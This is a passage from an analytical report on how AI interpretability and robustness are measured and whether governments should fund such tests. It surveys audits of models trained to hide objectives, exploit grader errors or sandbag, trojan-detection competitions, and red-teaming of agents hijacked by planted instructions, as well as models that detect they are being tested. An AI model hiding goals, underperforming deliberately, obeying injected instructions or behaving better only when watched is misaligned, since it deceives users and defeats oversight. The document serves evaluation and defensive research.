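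Several circuits may also do equally well. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for anyone who claims to have found the smallest circuit for a task. Its criteria include whether the circuit is sufficient and necessary, whether it works on new data, and whether the search finds it again from a different random start. In a trial, a toy explanation of the "Ruth and Omar" type of task met most of the criteria but failed two. Its makers had not tried other random starts. They had also removed parts one by one without checking what happened when two parts were tied for removal, where a different choice might have left a different circuit.

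### Models with a hidden trait

In other planted-answer tests, researchers hide an undesirable trait in a language model and auditors try to find it. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published such a test, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit supposed errors in the program that grades a model's answers during training. One invented error was that the program gave recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate, so the model would add chocolate where it didn't belong. The model also learned not to admit what it was doing.

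Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could inspect its internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, failed. This is better evidence for the value of access than for interpretability in particular, because the successful teams could also search the training data for clues. In July 2025 Anthropic gave the same model to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

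One model with one hidden objective is a small test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Asking any of the models directly does not reveal its hidden behaviour. An AI agent investigates each model with a set of tools that the tester can change, so each tool can be compared with others using the same agent. Tools that examine a model's internals could help, but the agent did best with tools that only tested the model's behaviour, using a second model to write many varied prompts for it. Some tools that did well on their own did not help the agent when it had to decide how to use them. The work came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, so Anthropic supported all three of these studies.

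The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023, ran a similar publicly funded test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. A second team examined both the models' behaviour and their internals but could not reliably identify which ones were underperforming.

### Do the results carry over to ordinary models?

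Ordinary training can produce mechanisms unlike anything a builder would plant. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network added numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours. The network represented the numbers as rotations around circles and combined them with trigonometry. Someone planting this ability would probably have written ordinary addition with a subtraction at the end. Later that year, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that other networks had learned a different procedure for the same task. These studies are good evidence that people can sometimes recover an unplanted mechanism, but the networks were tiny and the researchers knew the correct answer to every sum.

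Sheshadri and colleagues found that models that had learned a hidden behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and that better training against confession made auditing harder still. A tool's success rate therefore depends heavily on how the builders planted the trait, and a trait that a model picked up by accident may be harder or easier to find than any of the planted ones.

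Planting a trait can also leave traces. Julian Minder and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of language models before and after training on a narrow subject. Even on unrelated text, the difference revealed the subject of the training. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed much of this effect. An auditing tool might therefore do well on planted traits by detecting a trace that an ordinary model wouldn't have.

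Auditors in these tests also usually know that there is something to find, which makes false alarms look less important than they are. Suppose a tool detects 80% of models with a certain trait and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 20 models in 1,000 have the trait, the tool will flag 16 of them and 98 without it, so only about one alarm in seven will be correct. A planted-answer test can measure the false alarm rate if it includes models without the trait, but it can't measure how common the trait is outside the test.

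Planted-answer tests seem more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them. If a method can't find a simple planted circuit, there is little reason to trust what it finds in a large language model. The comparison with ordinary models may also never be complete, because researchers have not settled whether a trained network has one correct explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this as an open question and adds that different kinds of method are scored on different measures, which makes their results hard to compare.

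### What a regulator could certify in December 2026

If the bank's software is a short table of points, such as 20 for a steady job and 15 for no missed payments, a regulator could certify that the explanation for a refusal is correct, because the table shows the whole decision process.

For a neural network, a regulator could certify the result of a well-run user study. For example, the study might show that loan officers who saw explanations overruled more of the software's mistakes than colleagues who did not, and by how much. The certificate would apply only to those users, that task and that version of the software. This could be enough for some purposes, perhaps including the EU AI Act's requirement that organisations using high-risk systems be able to interpret the output.

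A regulator could also certify that an auditing tool finds a given share of planted traits, with a given rate of false alarms. This blind test would need new models that are kept private, because Sheshadri and colleagues released theirs to the public.

No current method would let a regulator certify that an explanation gives the real reasons for a large network's output, or that a model has no hidden traits. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a 2026 guide for university research teams, still treats making testable claims about what causes a model's decisions as a research challenge. There is also no defensible overall grade for interpretability that a ministry could use to rank two systems.

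Some narrower questions about causes have answers. A tester can take 10,000 loan applications, change only the postcode, and run the software again. If no decision changes, the regulator can certify that the postcode field made no difference to those applications. The software might still infer the neighbourhood from the applicant's school or her employer's address, so the tester would have to think of those and change them too.

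## Attempts to measure robustness, 2018 to 2026

Robustness should be easier to measure than interpretability, because the tester usually knows the right answer. A blurred photograph of a ship still shows a ship, so its original label still applies. But nobody can test every kind of blur, weather and deliberate tampering, so every robustness test uses a selection of changes, and its score can be misleading if the selection is poor.

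### Photographs under changed conditions

Much of the research on changed conditions has used ImageNet, a large academic collection of labelled photographs. In the standard test, a classifier sorts 50,000 photographs into 1,000 categories. The test photographs closely resemble the ones the classifier was trained on, so a high score is weak evidence of how well it would perform on different images.

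In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) used software to damage the test photographs. Their ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and artificial fog, at five strengths each, for a total of 75 corruptions. The damaged photographs keep their original labels, so they don't need relabelling. A second set, ImageNet-P, contains sequences in which a picture changes gradually, to test how stable a classifier's answers are.

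Other variants used new pictures. ImageNet-A (2019) contains 7,500 unedited photographs that a standard classifier got wrong, and ImageNet-R (2020) contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of ImageNet categories. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Although they had not tried to make the test harder, classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs than on the original test set.

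The obvious measure is the drop from ordinary to shifted accuracy. But a poor classifier can have a small drop, as in the port example. Rohan Taori and colleagues (2020) proposed a better comparison, which they called effective robustness. The tester takes many standard classifiers, plots their shifted accuracy against their ordinary accuracy and fits a curve. The curve gives the shifted accuracy to expect at any level of ordinary accuracy, and

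effective robustness = shifted accuracy − expected shifted accuracy

Suppose classifiers with 80% ordinary accuracy usually score 68% on the new photographs. One that scores 74% instead has an effective robustness of 6 points.

Unless a measure accounts for accuracy on undamaged photographs, progress in accuracy can look like progress in robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much corruption raised a classifier's error rate. By this measure, they found negligible change between AlexNet, a network from 2012, and the much more accurate ResNet networks that followed. The newer networks made fewer mistakes on damaged photographs mainly because they made fewer mistakes on all photographs.

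A large gain in effective robustness can also be hard to interpret. In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. One version scored 76.2% on the standard ImageNet test, the same as an older network, but 88.9% on ImageNet-R, where the older network scored 37.7%. CLIP's training pictures probably included many drawings and cartoons, so the redrawn pictures in ImageNet-R may have resembled what it was trained on. Testers who don't know what a system was trained on can't tell how much the test conditions differ from its training conditions.

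Success on one kind of change is also a poor predictor of success on another. Taori and colleagues ran 204 classifiers under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial damage often gave little or no robustness to natural changes, such as newly collected photographs. Training on larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped. The ImageNet-R paper gave somewhat more reason for optimism, because artificial damage during training did help with some real changes, but no method it tested helped with all of them. The port therefore needs photographs of ships in real fog and can't rely on an ImageNet-C score, even though ImageNet-C includes artificial fog.

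Such tests can also underestimate robustness. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey, quotes the objection that ImageNet-C treats every corrupted picture as the classifier's first with that corruption. A camera with a dirty lens takes thousands of pictures with the same marks, and software could adapt after the first few.

### Attackers and the upper-bound problem

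*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier work showing that networks that withstand random noise can still fail under deliberate attack. Researchers therefore use a stricter measure for attacks called robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that a system still handles correctly under the worst change the rules allow. One rule might be that no pixel may become more than 3% brighter or darker.

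Computing robust accuracy exactly would require trying every allowed change to every picture, and there are far too many. An attack searches for a change that makes the model misclassify a picture. If it finds one, the picture fails. If it finds none, either no such change exists or the search missed it. Accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Suppose a classifier labels 95% of 1,000 photographs correctly without an attack, 60% under a weak attack and 5% under a stronger one. Its robust accuracy is at most 5%, and could be zero. If its developer had tried only the weak attack, the developer would have published a figure of 60% without making any counting errors.

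Using both attacks can lower the bound further. If the weak attack succeeds on 10 of the 50 photographs that survived the stronger one, only 40 survive both, and the bound falls to 4%.

A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. For some classifiers, a tester can prove that no allowed change to a given photograph alters the answer. If the tester can prove this for 20 of the 1,000 photographs, robust accuracy is between 2% and 4%. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test photographs with high statistical confidence, but only against very small changes. Such guarantees also cover only mathematically defined changes, which would normally not include a repainted hull.

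*ARMOR++* (2026) provides a recent example of a robustness bound that changed under a stronger attack. The researchers trained a detector of AI-generated fake images on attacked examples to make it more robust. A standard attack then succeeded in 6.1% of cases and a stronger one in 19.8%. They had not tuned the stronger attack to this defence, and they warn that broader claims about robustness would require a test with an attack tuned to it.

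### Published defences that failed

The inventors of a new defence usually test it themselves, and they have little reason to look hard for a stronger attack. Other researchers have repeatedly done that work.

In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs. The next year, with Anish Athalye, they examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted. Seven relied on an effect that made standard attacks fail without making the network much safer. The team defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they examined. This result is more worrying because their inventors had tried to use adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the defence under test. Also in 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran an automatic set of attacks on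 more than 50 published models. In all but one case they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

These counts don't measure what share of all published defences would fail, because re-testers may choose easy targets. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023), Carlini openly chose a defence partly because a top security venue had accepted it and partly because it was "obviously insecure". The 2018 study is better evidence of the overall share, since it covered nearly every defence of a certain type from one conference.

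The AI-Guardian case also illustrates a check that a regulator could demand. An attack with no limit on how much it may change a picture should always succeed, because it can replace the whole picture. The attacks in the defence's original evaluation failed even when allowed almost unlimited changes, so the attacks must have been faulty, and their failure was no evidence that the defence worked.

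### GARD and its Armory testbed

DARPA started its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. DARPA (2019) said that existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance. As an example of an attack, it described an altered stop sign that a car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The programme was to develop a theory of why AI systems are vulnerable, build broader defences and test them.

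GARD's researchers built Armory, a public software testbed. Each scenario in Armory fixes the data, the task and the attack, so another laboratory can repeat the test exactly. A researcher picks a scenario, and Armory runs the system with and without the attack. According to DARPA (2021), users can also alter the scenarios to see whether a defence gives consistent results across a range of attacks. Armory takes its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library that GARD helped to develop further. The research organisation MITRE supplied datasets. Executive Gov (2021) also lists a public benchmark of real-world attacks with printed patches.

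This made tests repeatable but didn't solve the upper-bound problem. Armory runs known attacks, so a good score shows only that a defence withstands those attacks. GARD also sought to train evaluators. Google Research contributed practice defences with known faults, so that researchers could learn to find them before testing their own work. These defences serve as a planted-answer test of the evaluator. They seem a good use of public money, since inventors who can't attack their own defences properly will go on publishing wrong figures.

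*What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (2021) cited GARD as one model for how government could act as an "honest broker" and test commercial products impartially. GARD was due to wind down in the 2024 fiscal year. According to DefenseScoop (2024), some of its tools went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, and Matt Turek of DARPA said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses". That is a comparison with other defences, and strong attackers had defeated so many of those that it gives little assurance to someone who has to approve a system.

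### TrojAI

An attacker can also tamper with a model before the customer receives it, for example by planting a trojan. A trojan is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain patch in a picture or word in a text. Ordinary testing misses it because the test inputs don't contain the trigger.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme on trojans, in 2019 and started it in 2020. Research teams wrote detectors, programs that examine a model and estimate the probability that it has a trojan. NIST and several other laboratories built models with and without trojans to test the detectors, which made TrojAI a planted-answer test. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) counts 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans.

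In most rounds, NIST divided the models into three sets. It published the training set and kept the test set on its own computers. Teams could submit a finished detector about twice a day and see its score on the test set. NIST also kept a holdout set to check whether a team had merely adapted to the test set through repeated submissions. The detectors ran without a network connection or human help.

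At first NIST scored detectors by cross-entropy loss. If a detector gives probability *p* that a model has a trojan, the loss is −ln *p* when the model has one and −ln(1 − *p*) when it doesn't, averaged over all models. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 50% gets 0.693. Confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. For example, a detector that gives a probability of 1% for a model with a trojan gets a loss of 4.6 for that model. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities to avoid such penalties, which didn't improve detection. So NIST switched to the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a random model with a trojan a higher score than a random model without one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

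These are the best reported results of single detectors in 17 of the rounds, with the loss measured on the holdout set:

| Round | Task of the models | Models built | Best loss | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classifying images | 1,200 | 0.225 | |
| 2 | Classifying images | 1,392 | 0.383 | |
| 3 | Classifying images | 1,584 | 0.293 | |
| 4 | Classifying images | 1,583 | 0.318 | |
| 5 | Judging the sentiment of texts | 2,664 | 0.241 | |
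| 6 | Judging the sentiment of texts | 1,008 | 0.296 | |
| 7 | Finding names in texts | 960 | 0.322 | |
| 8 | Answering questions | 840 | 0.399 | |
| 9 | The three text tasks together | 1,050 | 0.391 | |
| 10 | Finding objects in images | 432 | | 0.96 |
| 11 | Classifying images | 720 | | 0.99 |
| 12 | Spotting malicious PDF files | 360 | | 0.99 |
| 13 | Finding objects in images | 486 | | 0.93 |
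| 14 | Navigating a simple game | 714 | | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answering questions | 360 | | 0.99 |
| 16 | Navigating a varied game | 814 | | 1.00 |
| 19 | Generating text (large language models) | 24 | | 1.00 |

The excellent later scores came from detectors that teams had tuned to each round. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a simple detector based on statistical differences in a model's internal numbers. Its best AUC was 0.99 in round 11 but 0.56 in round 13, barely better than guessing. Adapting a method from images to text also took substantial work.

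NIST's analysts needed the holdout set, a second blind set, to tell whether combinations of several teams' detectors would work beyond the test models. One combination, fitted on the test models of round 8, had a loss of 0.334 on those models but 0.701 on the holdout models, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. In round 3, the best combination had similar losses on the test models (0.165) and the holdout models (0.171).

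The perfect score for large language models comes from only 12 test models. If half of them had trojans, random guessing would rank every trojaned model above every clean one about once in 924 tries, so luck is unlikely to explain the score. But the builders had kept only models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When analysts ran four perfect-scoring detectors on models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly chance. Such triggers may still be good enough for an attacker who can try many times.

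In TrojAI's answer key, a model was "clean" if its builders had not planted a trojan in it. But such a model can still learn a false shortcut, such as linking cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit in much the same way. Detectors often flagged models with these shortcuts, and the detections counted as false alarms. A buyer therefore can't conclude from a "clean" label that a model has no exploitable shortcuts.

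From 2022 the programme also worked on removing trojans. It scored each repair by its fidelity, which is the share of the attack's success that the repair eliminates multiplied by the share of ordinary accuracy that survives. If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Some repairs scored well, but Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because defenders can't be certain that nothing remains.

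They also regard blind testing as crucial, although it required research teams to write far more dependable software than usual. Detection became harder as models grew, and they describe the traditional methods as obsolete for today's large language models. They had hoped more outside researchers would take part. TrojAI succeeded more as a measuring programme than as a source of ready-made detectors. It produced thousands of public models with known answers, and its scores exposed the detectors' weaknesses.

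### Hijacked agents

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Someone can hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it reads, so that it follows those instead of its user's. In January 2025 the NIST centre that tests AI systems, which became CAISI later that year, published tests of an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The centre used AgentDojo, a public test from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, team chat and banking. In each scenario the agent has a legitimate task and encounters a planted instruction to do something harmful, and the tester records whether it carries out that instruction.

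CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Staff from the centre and UK AISI then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. A buyer who saw only the first figure would have thought the agent resisted 89% of attacks, when the true figure was at most 19%.

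Across five harmful tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on a single try and 80% when the testers made 25 tries. If every task had carried the same independent 57% chance on each try, at least one of 25 tries would almost certainly have succeeded. The smaller rise means that the tasks differed greatly, with some hijacks working easily and others hardly at all. The centre recommends reporting each task separately, because sending a harmless email and stealing a user's files are very different failures. It also fixed errors in AgentDojo, added tests for three more serious risks and released the code.

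About a year later, the centre helped to analyse a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attempt succeeded against every model, so all 13 failed by the strict standard of the worst allowed input. But attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true.

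Robustness might be better measured by how much effort an attack takes than by whether one exists. There is no standard unit of effort yet, since 1,000 tries by an expert count for more than 1,000 by a beginner. DARPA's AI Forge programme still lists credible benchmarking of adversarial robustness as an open challenge.

Defences for language models have had much the same history as those for image classifiers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Milad Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve language model defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although many had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

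*AttriGuard* (2026) reports much better figures for its defence. Its inventors' adaptive attacks succeeded in 6.56% of cases with one language model and 9.84% with another, while several rival defences did far worse. Raising the limit from 200 to 500 queries per case did not help the attacker on the model where they tried this. But because adaptive attacks are expensive, the test covered only 61 cases, and the percentages represent four and six successes. Sampling error alone means the true rate for the first model could be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. The inventors were also testing their own work, as were the inventors of the thirteen defences Tramèr examined. AttriGuard's result is promising but not enough for certification until an outside team has tried to defeat the defence.

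Some designers restrict what the agent can do instead of searching for attacks. CaMeL, one such system, keeps the user's instructions separate from untrusted material and uses fixed rules to block unauthorised data transfers. It completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee in place. Like a proof for an image classifier, the guarantee covers only what its rules describe, so someone still has to decide which transfers to forbid.

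## The 2021 proposal for publicly funded measures and the arguments over it

GARD, TrojAI and the tests of hijacked agents each began when an agency decided to pay for one particular measure. In August 2021 Whittlestone and Clark made a general case for such spending, arguing that governments should track AI as routinely as they track inflation or road traffic, and should help create measures where none exist.

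Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models such measures would test. Anthropic later lobbied for the idea. Its *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023) cited the paper and asked Congress for $15 million and 22 more staff positions for AI work at NIST. When the US AI Safety Institute agreed in 2024 to work with Anthropic, Clark welcomed the institute's testing of the company's models, according to THE Journal's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute to Collaborate with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

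An AI company can gain from a public test, because taxpayers pay for it and a good official result helps sell the product. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) lists a market for certification among the benefits. A company can also lose if the test finds faults it would have kept quiet about. Clark's position is a good reason to check the argument's premises carefully, but it doesn't make them false.

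### What Whittlestone and Clark proposed

Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. An official decides what to find out, looks for an existing tool and, if there is none, works with others to build one. Monitoring means repeating the measurement over time. For example, testing a ship classifier in fog once is measurement, while repeating the test every six months on every classifier that ports can buy is monitoring, and could reveal that new products handle fog worse than old ones. If a comparison of several such series showed that AI for attacking computer systems was improving faster than AI for defending them, a government might put more money into defence.

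Whittlestone and Clark want the government to fund research on how to evaluate traits that officials need to assess but have no usable measure for. The money could also pay for datasets and for testbeds, which are fixed settings where different systems face the same task. Once there is an accepted measure, the government can offer grants or prizes for better scores on it. The measure has to come first because judges would otherwise award prizes based on their impressions.

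Competitions can also produce information where measurement is difficult. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran a yearly contest in which robots picked items and stowed them on shelves, and each round showed what robots could do at the time. Amazon then ended the contest. Whittlestone and Clark believe it did so because it was disappointed with the progress, and they suggest that governments look for better ways to test robots.

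Whittlestone and Clark want governments to set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure, such as combined datasets, search tools and indexes, though universities and companies could do much of the technical work. A government that owns this infrastructure can reuse it when its policy changes, without depending on a contractor. They warn that a new measurement body could produce numbers that no policymaker uses, so they recommend starting with small pilot projects for departments with a clear need.

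Under the 2021 proposal, officials would test only what an ordinary customer could buy, without privileged access to a company's internal information. Governments have since gone beyond that limit. By 2026, NIST's testing centre had voluntary agreements with five companies, some of which covered testing before release, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

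### A test as a public good

A published test is a public good because many people can use it at once and it is hard to withhold from those who don't pay. Rowe and colleagues made the same argument for TREC.

Suppose a robustness test costs 6 million to build, and ten firms would each gain 1 million from it. Together they would gain 10 million, so the test is worth building. But a firm that builds it alone would pay 6 million to gain 1 million, so no firm builds it.

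The firms could share the cost through a consortium. This is what happens with different numbers of members, if the test is open to everyone:

| Members | Each member pays | Each member's net gain | Each non-member's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 million | −5.00 million | 1 million |
| 5 | 1.20 million | −0.20 million | 1 million |
| 6 | 1.00 million | 0 | 1 million |
| 8 | 0.75 million | 0.25 million | 1 million |
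| 10 | 0.60 million | 0.40 million | (none) |

With ten members, every firm gains, but any one firm would gain more by leaving and letting the other nine pay. If five leave, the rest lose money and the project collapses. A contract that takes effect only if all ten sign would solve this in theory, since a firm that refuses would get nothing. In practice, a firm might still refuse and bet that the other nine will go ahead without it. The consortium could also keep the test from non-members, but then new companies, buyers and officials couldn't use it.

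Still, companies sometimes cooperate, and several large AI developers fund joint safety work through the Frontier Model Forum. So the public-good argument is not very strong for a test that mainly benefits a few large firms, but it is much stronger when the benefits go to other people. If each firm would gain only 200,000 from the same test while hospital patients would gain 15 million, the ten firms together would pay at most 2 million, however well they cooperated. They would probably pay less for a test that might embarrass them.

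A government can misjudge the benefits too, because firms that want a free test have a reason to exaggerate its value to them. If each of the ten firms really gains 500,000 and nobody else benefits, the government spends 6 million to produce 5 million in benefits.

The invented cost is realistic. In *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs*, Krier and Wang propose a US office that would commission evaluations, and they budget $5 million for each. Their pilot would produce five for $50 million, or $10 million each, including the office's own costs. They also note that small teams have launched influential benchmarks without the government. That rather weakens their case for public money in general, because a few people with a donor can evidently build some tests. The case is better for tests that need expensive shared data. One of their examples would test whether AI can predict which drugs will succeed.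 It needs a large anonymised collection of past clinical trials, which no single company has a reason to assemble for everyone.

### Information and expertise

Companies have information about their systems that officials need to make good decisions. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, the hardware, the computing power used in training and how the company built the training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute used this example to argue that a government relying on outside information is vulnerable.

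But a government can require companies to disclose such facts, which costs far less than building tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested standardised mandatory reporting as one option. This would work for facts that a company knows and withholds, but not for a trait that nobody can measure, because a developer without a valid test of robustness doesn't know how robust its own model is. The information argument therefore supports disclosure laws first, and public measures only for what disclosure can't supply.

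A more serious difficulty is that agencies may not be good at building tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, notes that much of the needed expertise and data is in the private sector. Agencies tend to be cautious with taxpayers' money, and bureaucracy slows them in new fields. The US has also kept its agency small. Anthropic found that NIST last got the AI staff and money it had requested in the 2020 budget. In January 2025, more than 90 groups, including OpenAI and the American Civil Liberties Union, supported NIST's request for an extra $47.7 million, according to ARI's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025). Its testing centre, CAISI, now gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). A lack of money may therefore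 explain some of the slowness that critics see.

A government can also avoid the problem by paying outsiders. ARC Prize Foundation's *Benchmarks Matter* recommends that a government draw on existing benchmark organisations "rather than build from scratch". Thurnherr and colleagues would keep in-house only the tests that need classified information or unusual independence, such as a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons.

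Whittlestone and Clark also argue that building measures trains public staff, who can then advise the rest of government. Outsourcing undermines this argument. Krier and Wang's office would have about ten programme managers and would build nothing itself, and people learn less about testing from writing tenders than from building tests. Staff who do build tests may soon leave for a company that pays more. Training seems the weakest argument for public money, since a government could train its staff without building a test. But the government does need enough skilled people to notice when a contractor has delivered a bad test.

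### Who should mark the work

Whittlestone and Clark worried that, unless governments took an active role, industry would take control of the standards for checking AI systems and companies would assess their own systems. A developer gains from a good result and can influence it by choosing the test, the settings and whether to publish. Hiring an outside evaluator only partly removes this conflict of interest because, as Thurnherr and colleagues note, an evaluator that needs repeat business has a reason to please its customers.

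The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that AI safety claims "rely entirely" on tests by AI companies or by vendors they select. This overstates the case, because public institutes also test models.

But governments have their own interests. They buy AI systems, want their own country's companies to succeed, and may prefer not to publish an embarrassing result. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the US testing centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. Two former officials later said that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News, critics feared that the findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology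 industry, while others thought the arrangement might bring the centre more prominence and money. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration also declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework.

The centre still publishes on methods. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked in late November for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, meaning how much an AI system helps people do something. Paying for a measure and judging systems with it are separate jobs, so if a government publishes a good test and then hides its own results, a university or another country can still run the test. Blind test data are harder to protect from politics, since only the body that holds them can do the scoring. A government could reduce that risk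 by giving the data to an independent body and committing in advance to publish every result.

### Keeping a series going

Monitoring works only if somebody repeats the same measurement for years. Whittlestone and Clark argued that projects tied to a think tank or company may not last long, while a government function with a legal mandate is more secure. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that some private efforts to track AI had stopped and that others depended on unpaid volunteers. NIST, by contrast, has tested face recognition products for more than two decades.

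But public bodies can close too. The US Congress shut its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science, in 1995. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that legislators were again trying to revive it in November 2026. The US testing centre's new director lost his job within days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned a few months later. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that a public institute could become a "single point of failure" if its budget shrinks, so they favour many evaluators with different funding sources.

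Public ownership therefore doesn't guarantee continuity. NIST's face tests probably lasted because agencies and companies kept using the results. A newer measure would be more likely to last if a second organisation held the data and could run the test.

### Official definitions

The longer an official series runs, the harder it becomes to correct a bad definition. Whittlestone and Clark want governments to publish rankings of AI systems, perhaps with something like the Energy Star label for efficient appliances, so that companies compete for a high place. If a ministry ranked ship classifiers by how much accuracy they lose in fog, the ranking could put a worse classifier first, as in the port example. Suppliers would then design products for the ranking, and those at the top would oppose any change.

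Clark had warned about single scores a year earlier, when he worked at OpenAI. In Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), he asked what happens if a face recognition system is good overall but very bad at recognising one group. A system that recognises 99% of people in a group that makes up 95% of the population, and 60% of everyone else, has an overall score of 97%.

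In the same interview he compared AI to a car industry without horsepower, where one company advertises its engine's "foxpower" and another its "flypower", so nobody can compare the engines. Horsepower doesn't measure everything about a car, but it is much better than having no common unit. An imperfect official measure can likewise be better than none, as long as the agency publishes the separate results along with the total and sets a date for revising the definition.

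### Measures that become targets

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that every measure of AI becomes less reliable with use. They start from the economist Charles Goodhart's observation in 1975 that people who know how they are being assessed begin to aim at the measure instead of the goal behind it. A company that judges programmers by lines of code, for example, gets long programs that may not be good. Gasser and colleagues think the problem is worse in AI because benchmark results can feed directly into a model's training, so the model can adapt to the test without anyone working out how.

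Krier and Wang see the same effect as the main benefit. They argue that because developers compete on well-known benchmarks, a government can steer research cheaply by commissioning a benchmark for a neglected problem. They cite FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. No model scored above 2% when FrontierMath was released in 2024, but the best model reached 25% within months.

Both effects are real, and which one is stronger depends on whether the easiest way to raise the score also improves the trait. A developer whose classifier is tested on foggy pictures can collect photographs from foggy harbours, which makes the classifier better. The developer can also find out which software added the fog to the test pictures and train on that software's output, which may raise the score without improving the classifier much.

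A tester can use new items to check how much of a rise in scores reflects better performance. Suppose scores on the old fog test rise from 60% to 85% in two years, while scores on new photographs of the same difficulty rise from 60% to 68%. Only 8 of the 25 points gained on the old test then reflect better performance in fog.

Gasser and colleagues want evaluators to do this kind of check routinely. They recommend watching for sudden jumps to near-perfect scores and for gains that don't appear in real use. They also recommend using several measures instead of one, and adding a sunset clause, which would make a benchmark invalid after a set time unless somebody revalidates it. A sunset clause would also help with the bad official definition, because the definition's supporters would have to defend it again.

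Withholding the test data, as NIST does on the platform that Kelley described, slows the decay. Gasser and colleagues accept that such steps are necessary but think they only delay it. They may be too pessimistic about scoring rules, because DARPA and NIST kept word error rate useful for decades by changing the recordings. But if the hypothetical 6 million test needs 1 million of new items in each of the following nine years, it costs 15 million over a decade. If a government pays only for the launch, the test will soon be obsolete.

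### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it does in ordinary use. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model told them apart with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Gasser and colleagues add that models can identify what a test is for.

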